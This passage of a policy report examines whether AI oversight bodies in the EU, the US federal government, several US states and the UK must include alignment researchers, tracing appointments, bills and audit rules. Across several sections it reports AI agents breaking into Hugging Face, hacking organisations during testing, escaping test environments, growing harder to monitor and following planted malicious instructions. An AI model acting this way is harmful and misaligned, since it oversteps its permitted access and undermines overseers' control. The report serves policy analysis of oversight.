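The AI Office has two weeks to judge whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking account of trade secrets. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons, which it does not have to do when it closes an alert. Even if the Office finds the request justified, the Regulation says only that it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission to issue.

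When documents arrive, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task can read them, and only for a limited time. The Regulation normally allows two contributors. The panel might then have to vote on an alert even though 57 of its members had never seen the best evidence for it. Those members would have to trust their three colleagues, so it would matter a great deal whether one of the three understood alignment. The Commission chooses who works on each task, after consulting the chair.

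### The October meeting and what followed

The Commission took almost a year to set up the panel. It opened the call for applications in June 2025, closed it in September and appointed the members on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties on general-purpose models began to apply. The panel had held its first meeting by the end of July.

That month, as Soares reported, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during testing. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the OpenAI incident with silence.

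On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The meeting covered incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. All three subjects are close to alignment research, since control and monitoring are central to it and self-improvement could make any failure harder to correct.

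The panel then contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety and security practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, cites a report that the Commission also wanted information on claims that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

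This is the clearest evidence so far that the panel's expertise has informed an enforcement decision. The questions are good because asking about every breach can reveal incidents that a company never announced, and asking what has changed since makes it harder for a company to treat each incident as an isolated accident. But the Commission doesn't say which questions came from the panel. The AI Office might have asked most of them anyway, since the incidents had been in the news for months. The overlap between the October agenda and the later questions about monitoring could mean that the panel influenced the AI Office, or that both were responding to the same events.

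In the process the Commission describes, the members also had this influence without using either of their formal powers. The AI Office was preparing its own requests and let the panel add to them. This is quicker than gathering 20 authorisations or 31 votes, but it works only while the AI Office wants the help.

On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time. The AI Office told members about its first enforcement actions and invited them to suggest topics for future work. They also discussed what the panel should do on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Almost six months after the appointments, the panel was still deciding the scope of its main projects, which is normal for a new committee of part-time members.

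### The AI Office's own staff

Because the AI Office decides what to do with alerts and requests, the knowledge of its staff may matter more than the composition of the panel. The Act requires the Commission to develop expertise through the office but doesn't list the specialisms it needs. Alignment expertise inside the office therefore depends on whom the Commission hires.

In July 2026 the Commission announced 38 more staff to monitor AI companies, according to WSOC-TV's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Even if all are technical, they have to cover everything from sexual deepfakes to cyberattacks on public infrastructure, at companies in Europe, America and China. The panel's 60 experts can add knowledge, but most have full-time jobs elsewhere and can't follow an investigation day to day.

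Uuk describes an open letter from civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories identified a related weakness in the Act, whose most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, including companies' safety test results. Checking a test result requires people who can rerun the test or find flaws in it, which is closer to a job for permanent staff than for a panel that meets a few times a year.

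The Commission has put one alignment researcher in a senior advisory role. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reports that the AI Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. The Act does not require the post or say that its holder must have a background in alignment, so a future Commission could leave it empty or give it to a specialist in another field.

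Abate was still on the Commission's list of panel members in November. This could help the panel, because someone inside the AI Office would understand an alert about misalignment and could explain it to officials. But it also makes the panel slightly less independent of the office it advises. The independence rules concern ties to AI companies and do not bar a member from working for the AI Office. If the panel sent an alert that the AI Office preferred to close, Abate could be advising both sides.

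### Ireland's seven-person board

The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national bodies enforce the Act's rules for most other AI systems. Ireland set up its own AI Office in the summer of 2026, under a law that the president signed on 21 July. According to Mondaq's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 Signed Into Law* (2026), the Irish office coordinates the country's bodies that enforce the Act. Its first chief executive, Paul Byrne, had been responsible for education, innovation and AI at Ireland's Medical Council.

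The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) reported the appointment of the seven-person board in August. Unlike the EU's panel, the Irish board helps to run its organisation, so each seat carries more authority. The board is also much smaller, and one alignment researcher would make up a seventh of it, a larger share than the eight on the EU's panel make up together.

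The Irish office's work is broad for a board of seven to oversee. Mondaq's *Ireland Publishes New National Digital And AI Strategy* lists four functions, including giving Irish regulators central access to technical expertise and encouraging businesses to adopt AI. A board overseeing both the promotion and the regulation of AI needs members who understand business and members who understand risk, and the two groups may want different things.

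Article 70 of the EU's AI Act requires national enforcement bodies to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, among other subjects. Because the list is joined by "and", a country can't satisfy the rule with cybersecurity specialists alone. But alignment is not on the list, and the requirement doesn't extend to board members.

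Not giving an alignment researcher a seat may be reasonable for a regulator that mostly deals with hiring software or medical devices. If a case raises a question about hidden behaviour, an Irish enforcement body can ask the EU's panel for help. The AI Office in Brussels has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, the Commission assigns a rapporteur and two contributors. Ireland can get an alignment researcher's help this way, as long as someone on its staff recognises that a reassuring test result needs a second opinion.

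## United States federal bodies

The EU must keep a scientific panel, but in the United States, alignment expertise at the federal institute that tests advanced AI models has depended on whom each administration wanted to hire. The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, and Congress set no qualifications for its leaders. Two administrations have since chosen alignment researchers for senior posts there, though one reversed its choice within days.

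### Paul Christiano and the AI Safety Institute

The US AI Safety Institute, as it was first called, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards but doesn't regulate companies. In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. Government Executive's *NIST adds 5 new members to its AI Safety Institute* describes him as a former OpenAI leader and the founder of the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit from which METR later split off. He had also led early research on training AI systems from human judgements, including the experiment in which a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object. He would easily have met this report's criterion for counting alignment researchers on the EU's panel.

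Christiano's job was to design and run tests of the most capable models, especially tests for abilities that could threaten national security. Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government when they developed a system that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang, and more join the federal AI safety board*). But the institute needed a developer's agreement to test a model before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave theirs in August 2024. If a test had revealed a danger, Christiano could have advised the developer and warned his superiors, but he could not have delayed the launch.

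In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat cited anonymous sources who said that NIST staff had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. The staff reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as a threat to human survival, would compromise the institute's objectivity. In 2023 he had put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, so there was some basis for thinking he would want more caution than the average citizen.

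The objection would have been more serious if Christiano had run the institute. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from economic policy, and Raimondo appointed four other people to the leadership team the same day, including Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist. An overcautious head of testing would have had to persuade colleagues with quite different backgrounds.

The same month, the Department of Homeland Security announced the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, a very different body. Thirteen of its 22 members were company chief executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Ed Bastian of Delta Air Lines. The governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle also joined. According to Morris, the board was to meet quarterly and advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, including how to protect power grids, transport and factories from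 attacks that use AI.

Executives were a reasonable choice for that task, because they know what their companies run and can act on a recommendation themselves. The board also had some alignment expertise, since Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published alignment research with Christiano and others. But because Amodei ran a developer, he had a great deal of money at stake in any advice about how strictly to treat developers. A law that reserved a seat for an AI safety expert but had no rule on financial ties would have let the department appoint him to that seat.

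### Collin Burns's few days as director

President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping commercial systems secure. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a shift of emphasis from safety to standards and innovation.

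In April 2026 the Commerce Department still picked an alignment researcher, Collin Burns, to direct the renamed centre. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, he had studied whether a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one, a small-scale version of the problem people would face in supervising models more capable than themselves.

The department selected Chris Fall for the job instead of Burns while Burns was still onboarding, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Other reports suggest that Burns had already started. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials had asked him to resign.

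The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. The Post reported that the White House had removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a legal fight with the company, which had told the Pentagon that it could not use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Post's explanation fits the timing, but the department's statements about Burns and Fall did not mention it. Burns's LinkedIn profile listed his work at Anthropic since December 2024, so the connection was easy to find.

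Recent employment at a developer can be a good reason to bar someone from a job testing that developer's models. A cooling-off rule like the one for accountants who chair the American audit board would have excluded Burns, along with any researcher who had just left OpenAI or Google. The reported objection, however, was to one company that had quarrelled with the government.

A qualification clause would not have protected Burns, but it could have affected who replaced him. Fall, his successor, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science, held senior research posts in the navy and spent more than three years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research for the government. Those are strong qualifications for running a scientific agency. Fall would have met a requirement for scientific leadership, but probably not one for a record of testing whether models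 behave as intended.

### An acting director with two jobs

Fall resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. A department official said the appointment had always been interim, but in April the department's spokesman had called Fall "the next Director" in a statement that did not describe the job as temporary. The official may still be right, but that would mean the department replaced an alignment researcher with someone it did not expect to stay.

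Arvind Raman became the centre's acting director only three weeks after taking office as director of NIST. ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) says his research at Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering, focused on atomic force microscopy, human biomechanics and electronics manufacturing. He understands measurement, which is NIST's main business, but he has to run NIST while leading the centre.

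The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press report carried by La Nación. By then the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

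### What the House bill asks of a director

Congress could make the post less dependent on each administration's preferences. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish the centre in law for five years and would authorise $20 million a year, twice what the centre currently receives. The draft, dated 16 June, leaves the bill's number and sponsor blank.

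The commerce secretary must ensure that the director "has the experience and is qualified to provide advice and leadership" in carrying out the director's duties. This clause names no field, so the experience it requires depends on those duties, most of which concern security. The director would evaluate defences against attacks such as tampering with a model, stealing it or bypassing its safeguards. The director would also arrange voluntary tests for risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear threats.

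The draft does not mention misalignment, deceptive behaviour or loss of control. An alignment researcher could work on some of the subjects it lists, such as making models more reliable and easier to interpret. The director may also assess any AI system he or she considers relevant. But a commerce secretary could satisfy the clause by appointing a security specialist or an experienced science administrator like Fall, without considering any alignment researchers.

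A short addition to the director's duties could change that. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department covering subjects such as loss of control and "scheming", meaning deception by an AI system. If the House bill made its director responsible for those subjects, the same vague clause would require someone qualified to lead work on them. This would be a weaker guarantee than explicitly requiring alignment expertise, because the secretary would still judge who was qualified. But the wording might become outdated more slowly, because it would describe the problems to be worked on instead of naming a field.

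The draft does more for specialist staff. It would let the secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal hiring and pay rules, with salaries up to the vice president's. That would help with recruitment, although AI companies can pay far more. The secretary would also have to report to Congress each year on any staff shortage that limited the director's work. If the centre had nobody who could judge whether a model was hiding its behaviour, the secretary could disclose that in this report.

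The White House would have to include the director in any interagency discussion of AI policy, and the director could send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. But the bill gives the centre no regulatory power, and it bars federal and state governments from regulating an activity using information about it that a company gave the centre. A tester who discovered a serious fault through a company's records could warn the White House, but a regulator could not use those records to order a correction.

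MeriTalk reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for making the centre a permanent part of NIST, rather than limiting it to the draft's five years. The bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. They would then need support from the new Democratic majorities described in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*.

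### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump named four officials to lead a new group, the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations, among others. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group has no statutory authority and no budget (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

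| Leader | Current office | Earlier career | Main task on the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chairman of the SEC, then US attorney in Manhattan | Chairs the force |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defence for research and engineering | Executive at Uber | Reporting of incidents and the response to them |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm | Critical infrastructure |
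| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Solicitor general of Virginia | Law enforcement and companies' responsibility |

None of the four has a background in alignment research. Clayton does know how a composition rule works, because he chaired the SEC when it appointed the members of the audit board. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* names the people who would lead the force's three committees but no technical staff. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the vice president and the defence secretary as members, and the investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice among the outside participants.

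The force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days from then to report to Trump, so its report is due in mid-February 2027. The report is to cover the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The force also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a separate study of risk. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists its three areas as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

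Alignment researchers would have most to contribute on model control. Sacks, who co-chairs the council, will lead the study. His background is in investment, though he has backed the idea of slowing AI development. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Clayton has rejected a pause, and Kupor has also rejected one. The council could recruit alignment researchers for the study, but if they recommended a delay, two of the officials receiving their advice would already have publicly opposed one.

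The force has taken on questions that call for technical judgement. Kupor wants the government to be able to check companies' safety claims itself, possibly with help from outside auditors, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that Clayton has said the force is considering whether to require companies to report incidents. Officials can collect reports of break-ins without knowing much about alignment, but they need more expertise to recognise a near miss or a fix that only hides the problem.

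METR is an obvious source of such expertise, but Stan reports that Ferguson's commission is investigating it, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. Even if the investigation is justified, METR's staff will probably be more guarded when they advise a group that Ferguson helps to lead.

The Justice Department set up its own task force in November to work with Clayton's. It targets foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, so it deals mainly with people who misuse or compromise AI systems. Fraud prosecutors and counter-intelligence officers are better suited to most of that work than alignment researchers are.

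### What continued without a permanent head

The federal centre's changes of leadership are a rough test of whether staff matter more than leaders. After the 2025 renaming, staff continued to test models and publish results. That September, they compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. AI agents built on one of DeepSeek's models were on average twelve times as likely as the American agents to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. This was mainly a security test, and the choice of a Chinese developer suited the administration's priorities, but it required people who could design and run a difficult evaluation.

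Work also continued after Fall left. A week after his resignation, NIST announced a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). On 16 October the centre and two security agencies published guidance on incidents that arise while companies train or test AI agents (The National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*).

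MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a workshop of more than 400 participants on AI incidents, and plans for a group on how to monitor and contain highly capable agents. NIST took up these subjects, which are close to alignment, while a microscopy specialist was acting head of the centre. This suggests that an agency can do relevant work without an alignment researcher in charge, as long as its staff or outside contributors know the subject. But much of this work came from NIST or the White House and not from the centre alone, and the workshop followed an instruction in the administration's AI plan, so it is weak evidence of how much the centre's own staff could achieve without a head.

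The centre stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. In August, members of Congress began asking why, La Nación reports. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the reason is unclear. Staff may have kept testing but lost permission to publish, or the testers may have been among those who left. The centre has an annual budget of $10 million, so a few departures could seriously weaken it.

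Two unnamed former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been instructed to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) notes that this has raised concerns about the centre's independence. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the AI industry, while others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, because a president who takes more interest in the centre's findings also has more reason to control them.

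A report on one model can embarrass its developer and any official who has praised it, unlike general guidance on incidents, which names no company. A permanent director might have defended publishing such a report, but a director whom the commerce secretary can replace within days would have little protection if they did the same. A duty to publish, like the one Congress imposed for the reactor committee's reports, would give the staff firmer support. The House bill lets the director decide whether to publish and requires the developer's consent before the centre can release any information the developer supplied.

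## California and other American states

None of the federal AI bodies has had to include an alignment researcher, but in August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have reserved a board seat for an expert in AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2026 he signed two laws under which the experts instead work for outside organisations that check AI companies' systems.

### The Board of Frontier Models

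The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take care to prevent catastrophes, such as a cyberattack that caused mass casualties, and to be able to shut a model down promptly. It would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

The governor would have appointed five members, subject to state Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and "an expert in artificial intelligence safety". The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee would have chosen two people of any background.

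The bill defined fifteen terms, but not "artificial intelligence safety". The closest term it defined was "artificial intelligence safety incident", which covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, the theft or escape of a model, the failure of important controls, and unauthorised use. The governor could have given the seat to an alignment researcher, who would know most about the first of these, or to a security specialist, who would know most about theft.

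The bill would have barred board members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated. This would have excluded a large developer's executives, researchers who held shares in it, and probably researchers who worked there. The industry member would therefore probably have come from a smaller company or one that used models without building them. But the bill set no cooling-off period, so a researcher could have left OpenAI, sold her shares and joined the board in the same week.

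Each member served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, so the governor could have dismissed the AI safety expert for giving unwelcome advice. The Senate would, however, have had to confirm a replacement.

The board's main power was to approve or reject rules. Each year from 2027, the Government Operations Agency would have had to update the computing threshold that brought a model under the law, write binding requirements for auditors, and issue guidance on preventing catastrophic harm. None of this could take effect without the board's approval. The board could not order a company to delay a release, and the attorney general would have enforced the law in court.

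An alignment researcher would have been most useful on the requirements for auditors. She could have opposed rules that let an auditor accept a good test result without checking whether the model had detected that it was being tested. But she would have had only one of nine votes, and the effect of rejecting a rule depended on its subject. Rejecting the agency's first threshold would have kept the bill's original figure of 10²⁶ operations in force, while rejecting the first guidance would have left developers with no state guidance.

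The bill also required the audit rules and guidance to be consistent with the federal AI Safety Institute's guidance. That would have tied them at first to work Paul Christiano was helping to lead, and a year later to the different priorities of the renamed institute.

### What Newsom objected to

Judging by the reasons Newsom (2024) gave in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, the veto had nothing to do with the board. He mentioned the board once, when he described the bill. His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

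The board would have reviewed the computing threshold every year, which might have helped with his concern that regulation must keep pace with the technology. But it could not have met his main objection, that the law would miss dangerous models that were cheap to train, because the $100 million minimum was written into the bill itself.

Newsom convened a group of AI researchers instead. They reported in June 2025, and the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites their report as the basis for the 2025 law SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The state's Department of Technology is responsible for recommending updates to the law and must take account of technical developments and the views of interested groups, according to the Governor of California (2025). The department can consult alignment researchers,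 but that is a much weaker guarantee of their influence than a voting seat.

### How SB 813 lost its commission

An earlier version of SB 813, one of the two laws Newsom signed in 2026, also included a reserved seat, but the final text does not. The bill began in 2025 as a plan for private certifiers. The attorney general would have designated them, and developers whose models they certified would have gained immunity from civil lawsuits, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025).

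By June 2026 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had replaced this with a public commission of seven. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists two business representatives, an accountant, the attorney general, and members representing civil society and workers. The governor would appoint the seventh member, an academic "with experience researching AI safety". This wording was narrower than SB 1047's because it required research experience. It would also have excluded a researcher at METR, which is not a university.

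The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for fields as different as healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. It preferred established standards bodies, which can draw on thousands of experts. This argument is strong for industry-specific standards but weaker for the problem of a model that behaves well only during tests. That problem could arise in a hospital or a bank, and it requires much the same expertise in both. Standards bodies also have the capture problem described earlier.

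The committee's staff suggested giving the commission more staff or adding working groups. By the end of August legislators had removed the commission and kept the working groups. The Chamber's objection may have contributed, but the bill's final text doesn't explain the change.

### Who judges a verifier's competence

Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It lets the Government Operations Agency designate independent verifiers, which are outside organisations with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant employs or engages people with "sufficient technical expertise", but the law does not say which kind or mention alignment, so the agency will have to decide whether a team of excellent security engineers is sufficient.

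The agency must also convene working groups that include "AI safety experts" and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. This consultation is the only place where the final law requires AI safety expertise. The agency can reject the experts' advice without explanation. The law also doesn't set a minimum number of experts or define AI safety.

Developers do not have to hire a verifier. Those that do will pay the verifier themselves at market rates, and the payment cannot depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. This gives developers some reason to seek an audit, but much less than the immunity in the 2025 draft would have.

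The second law, AB 1405, regulates a broader group of auditors, who check whether a company's controls for an AI system are good enough to comply with state law. From 2029 they must register with the same agency before selling these audits. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires an auditor to ensure that the people on each audit "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" to do the audit competently, including any specialist expertise the subject needs. On a plain reading, an audit of whether a developer can detect deception by its model would need someone who understands alignment.

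But the auditor first makes that judgement about its own staff. The agency can add standards of competence, investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register. To register, an auditor mostly just submits information, including any certificates it holds and a description of its services in up to 500 words.

The law treats licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards as having met its rules on independence and competence. Those standards require accountants to be competent for the work, but if the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy. That board would then have to investigate whether the accountant should have noticed that a model was hiding its behaviour.

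One rule in the law suits alignment research well, because it requires an auditor to describe what the audit did not assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access. This gives an alignment researcher a place to say that a test was inadequate. However, the auditor gives the report to the company. The agency can obtain the information it needs to investigate a complaint, but it doesn't automatically receive every report.

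AB 1405's limits on jobs in industry also loosened as the bill went through the legislature. Earlier versions would have barred auditors from accepting a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it. The final version bars this only during the audit, though former employees must still wait twelve months before auditing work for which they had significant responsibility. The SEC lawyers' record gives some support for relaxing the rule on later jobs, but those lawyers worked for the government, whereas a private auditor already depends on the company's fees.

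### Illinois and New York

Illinois's legislature went further in May 2026 by passing SB 315. The bill, as summarised by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would check whether the developer had substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own plan for preventing catastrophes. By July, Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign the bill, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

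According to the committee's summary, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The summary does not mention alignment or require a particular background. The requirement is hard to apply because AI auditing has few accepted standards. Several business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, told California's legislators in 2025 that the field was "virtually non-existent". An auditor who knew nothing about alignment could still confirm that a developer had run the tests it promised, without knowing whether those tests could detect misalignment.

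The Illinois bill would give state officials more information than California's laws do. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency could read the audit reports, which would have to name the people who did the audit, explain their methods and disclose conflicts of interest. An official who understood alignment could use these details to spot an audit team that lacked the right skills.

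Under the RAISE Act, New York's law on the most advanced AI models, a state office will assess large developers and publish annual reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Hochul's announcement listed the office's tasks but no qualifications for its staff. The department has enforced cybersecurity rules on financial companies since 2017, so its examiners should be good at checking whether a developer follows its own procedures, but they will need alignment researchers on staff or outside advice to judge whether those procedures are adequate.

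### Newsom's four advisers

After AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Newsom decided that California's new laws were too slow. On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing them, he issued an executive order that moved the deadline for verifier criteria from January 2028 to May 2027. He also directed two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, as Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reported.

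The agencies had to consider whether verifiers should work on site at AI companies, whether outsiders should check the companies' safety filings, whether developers should have to build an emergency "kill switch", and whether companies should report more kinds of loss of control. The kill switch idea revived part of SB 1047, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* noted.

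Newsom named four people to advise on the answers: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office; Rob Reich, formerly of the federal AI Safety Institute; and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor "focused on AI alignment" (Newsroom America, *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight*, 2026).

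Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist. With the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, she has compared a badly specified reward to an incomplete contract, which also leaves out much of what the parties want. That work would qualify her under the rule used above to count alignment researchers on the EU's panel. But most of her research concerns laws and institutions, and she is not known for testing advanced models. That focus suited the task of advising on legislation, and it shows how much the phrase "AI alignment" can cover. Hadfield had argued for years that governments should license private regulators, so her support for independent verifiers would be no surprise.

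The recommendations, released on 18 November, would have the state rather than companies set minimum safety standards, and would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement.

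The proposal to limit self-improvement goes beyond the four questions in the order and is closely related to alignment. The advisers may have asked for it, or the agencies may have added it in response to the year's incidents. The public account does not show who proposed what. The recommendations bind no one until the legislature acts, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor will decide how hard to press for them.

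### What the state still has to know

An outside verifier can hire a biologist for one audit and an alignment researcher for the next, which no board of seven or nine could do. It can also pay industry salaries out of its fees and change its tests without waiting for a legislature. Other states are interested too. TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 813, pointed to a similar proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut.

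The state then needs fewer experts, but they must be able to judge other experts. Suppose one verifier approves 19 of the 20 models it examines and another approves 14 of 20. The first may have clients with safer models, or it may use weaker tests, and an official can't tell which from the approval rates. The official could find out by giving both verifiers the same model with a known fault, or by reading the records of their tests. Either method would require alignment expertise. A developer choosing between the two verifiers has a reason to prefer the first whichever explanation is true.

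The PCAOB does this job for accountants, whose clients also choose and pay them. California has given the equivalent job to an administrative agency with no rule about who must work there. The agency estimated that running an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals the federal testing centre's entire budget, so the state could probably afford to hire several alignment researchers.

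A power to order shutdowns would make this expertise more urgent. An official might have only hours to decide whether a model had escaped its developer's control or merely malfunctioned. The verifier on site would know the model best, but it would be paid by the developer and might have approved the same model a month earlier. The state would need its own expert who could question the verifier's account.

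Only two roles in the table both carry a vote and require AI safety expertise, and they are the only two that were never created.

| Body or role | Wording on expertise | Who appoints or selects | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety seat on SB 1047's board (vetoed) | "An expert in artificial intelligence safety" | Governor, with Senate confirmation | One of nine votes on state rules and guidance |
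| Academic seat on SB 813's commission (removed) | "Experience researching AI safety" | Governor | One of seven votes on standards for audits |
| Independent verifier under SB 813 | Staff with "sufficient technical expertise" | Government Operations Agency designates; developer hires | Assesses a developer's models if asked |
| Working groups under SB 813 | Must include "AI safety experts" | Government Operations Agency | Advise the agency |
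| Registered auditor under AB 1405 | Staff with the knowledge and skills each audit needs | Auditor picks its staff; company hires the auditor | Reports to the company on its controls |
| Auditor under Illinois's SB 315 | Must follow accepted auditing standards | Developer | Reports on compliance; state officials can read the report |
| New York's RAISE Act office | None in the governor's announcement | Department of Financial Services | Assesses developers and publishes annual reports |
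| Newsom's four advisers | "Leading experts", one of them focused on alignment | Governor | Advised on changes to state law |

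## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the international panels

The British government has hired its own testers, whereas California's officials will have to judge testers who work for someone else. Since 2023, Britain has recruited AI researchers, including some alignment researchers, into what is now the AI Security Institute, which has no regulatory power.

### From taskforce to institute

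The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce. The taskforce argued in its first progress report, in September 2023, that a neutral third party had to develop technical tests, because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". It also announced an advisory board drawn from AI research and national security.

techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* names seven members. Two were Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who now sits on the EU's panel. They joined the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and two other senior security officials. An alignment researcher could therefore speak directly to the people who would handle an emergency, although no rule required the government to include one.

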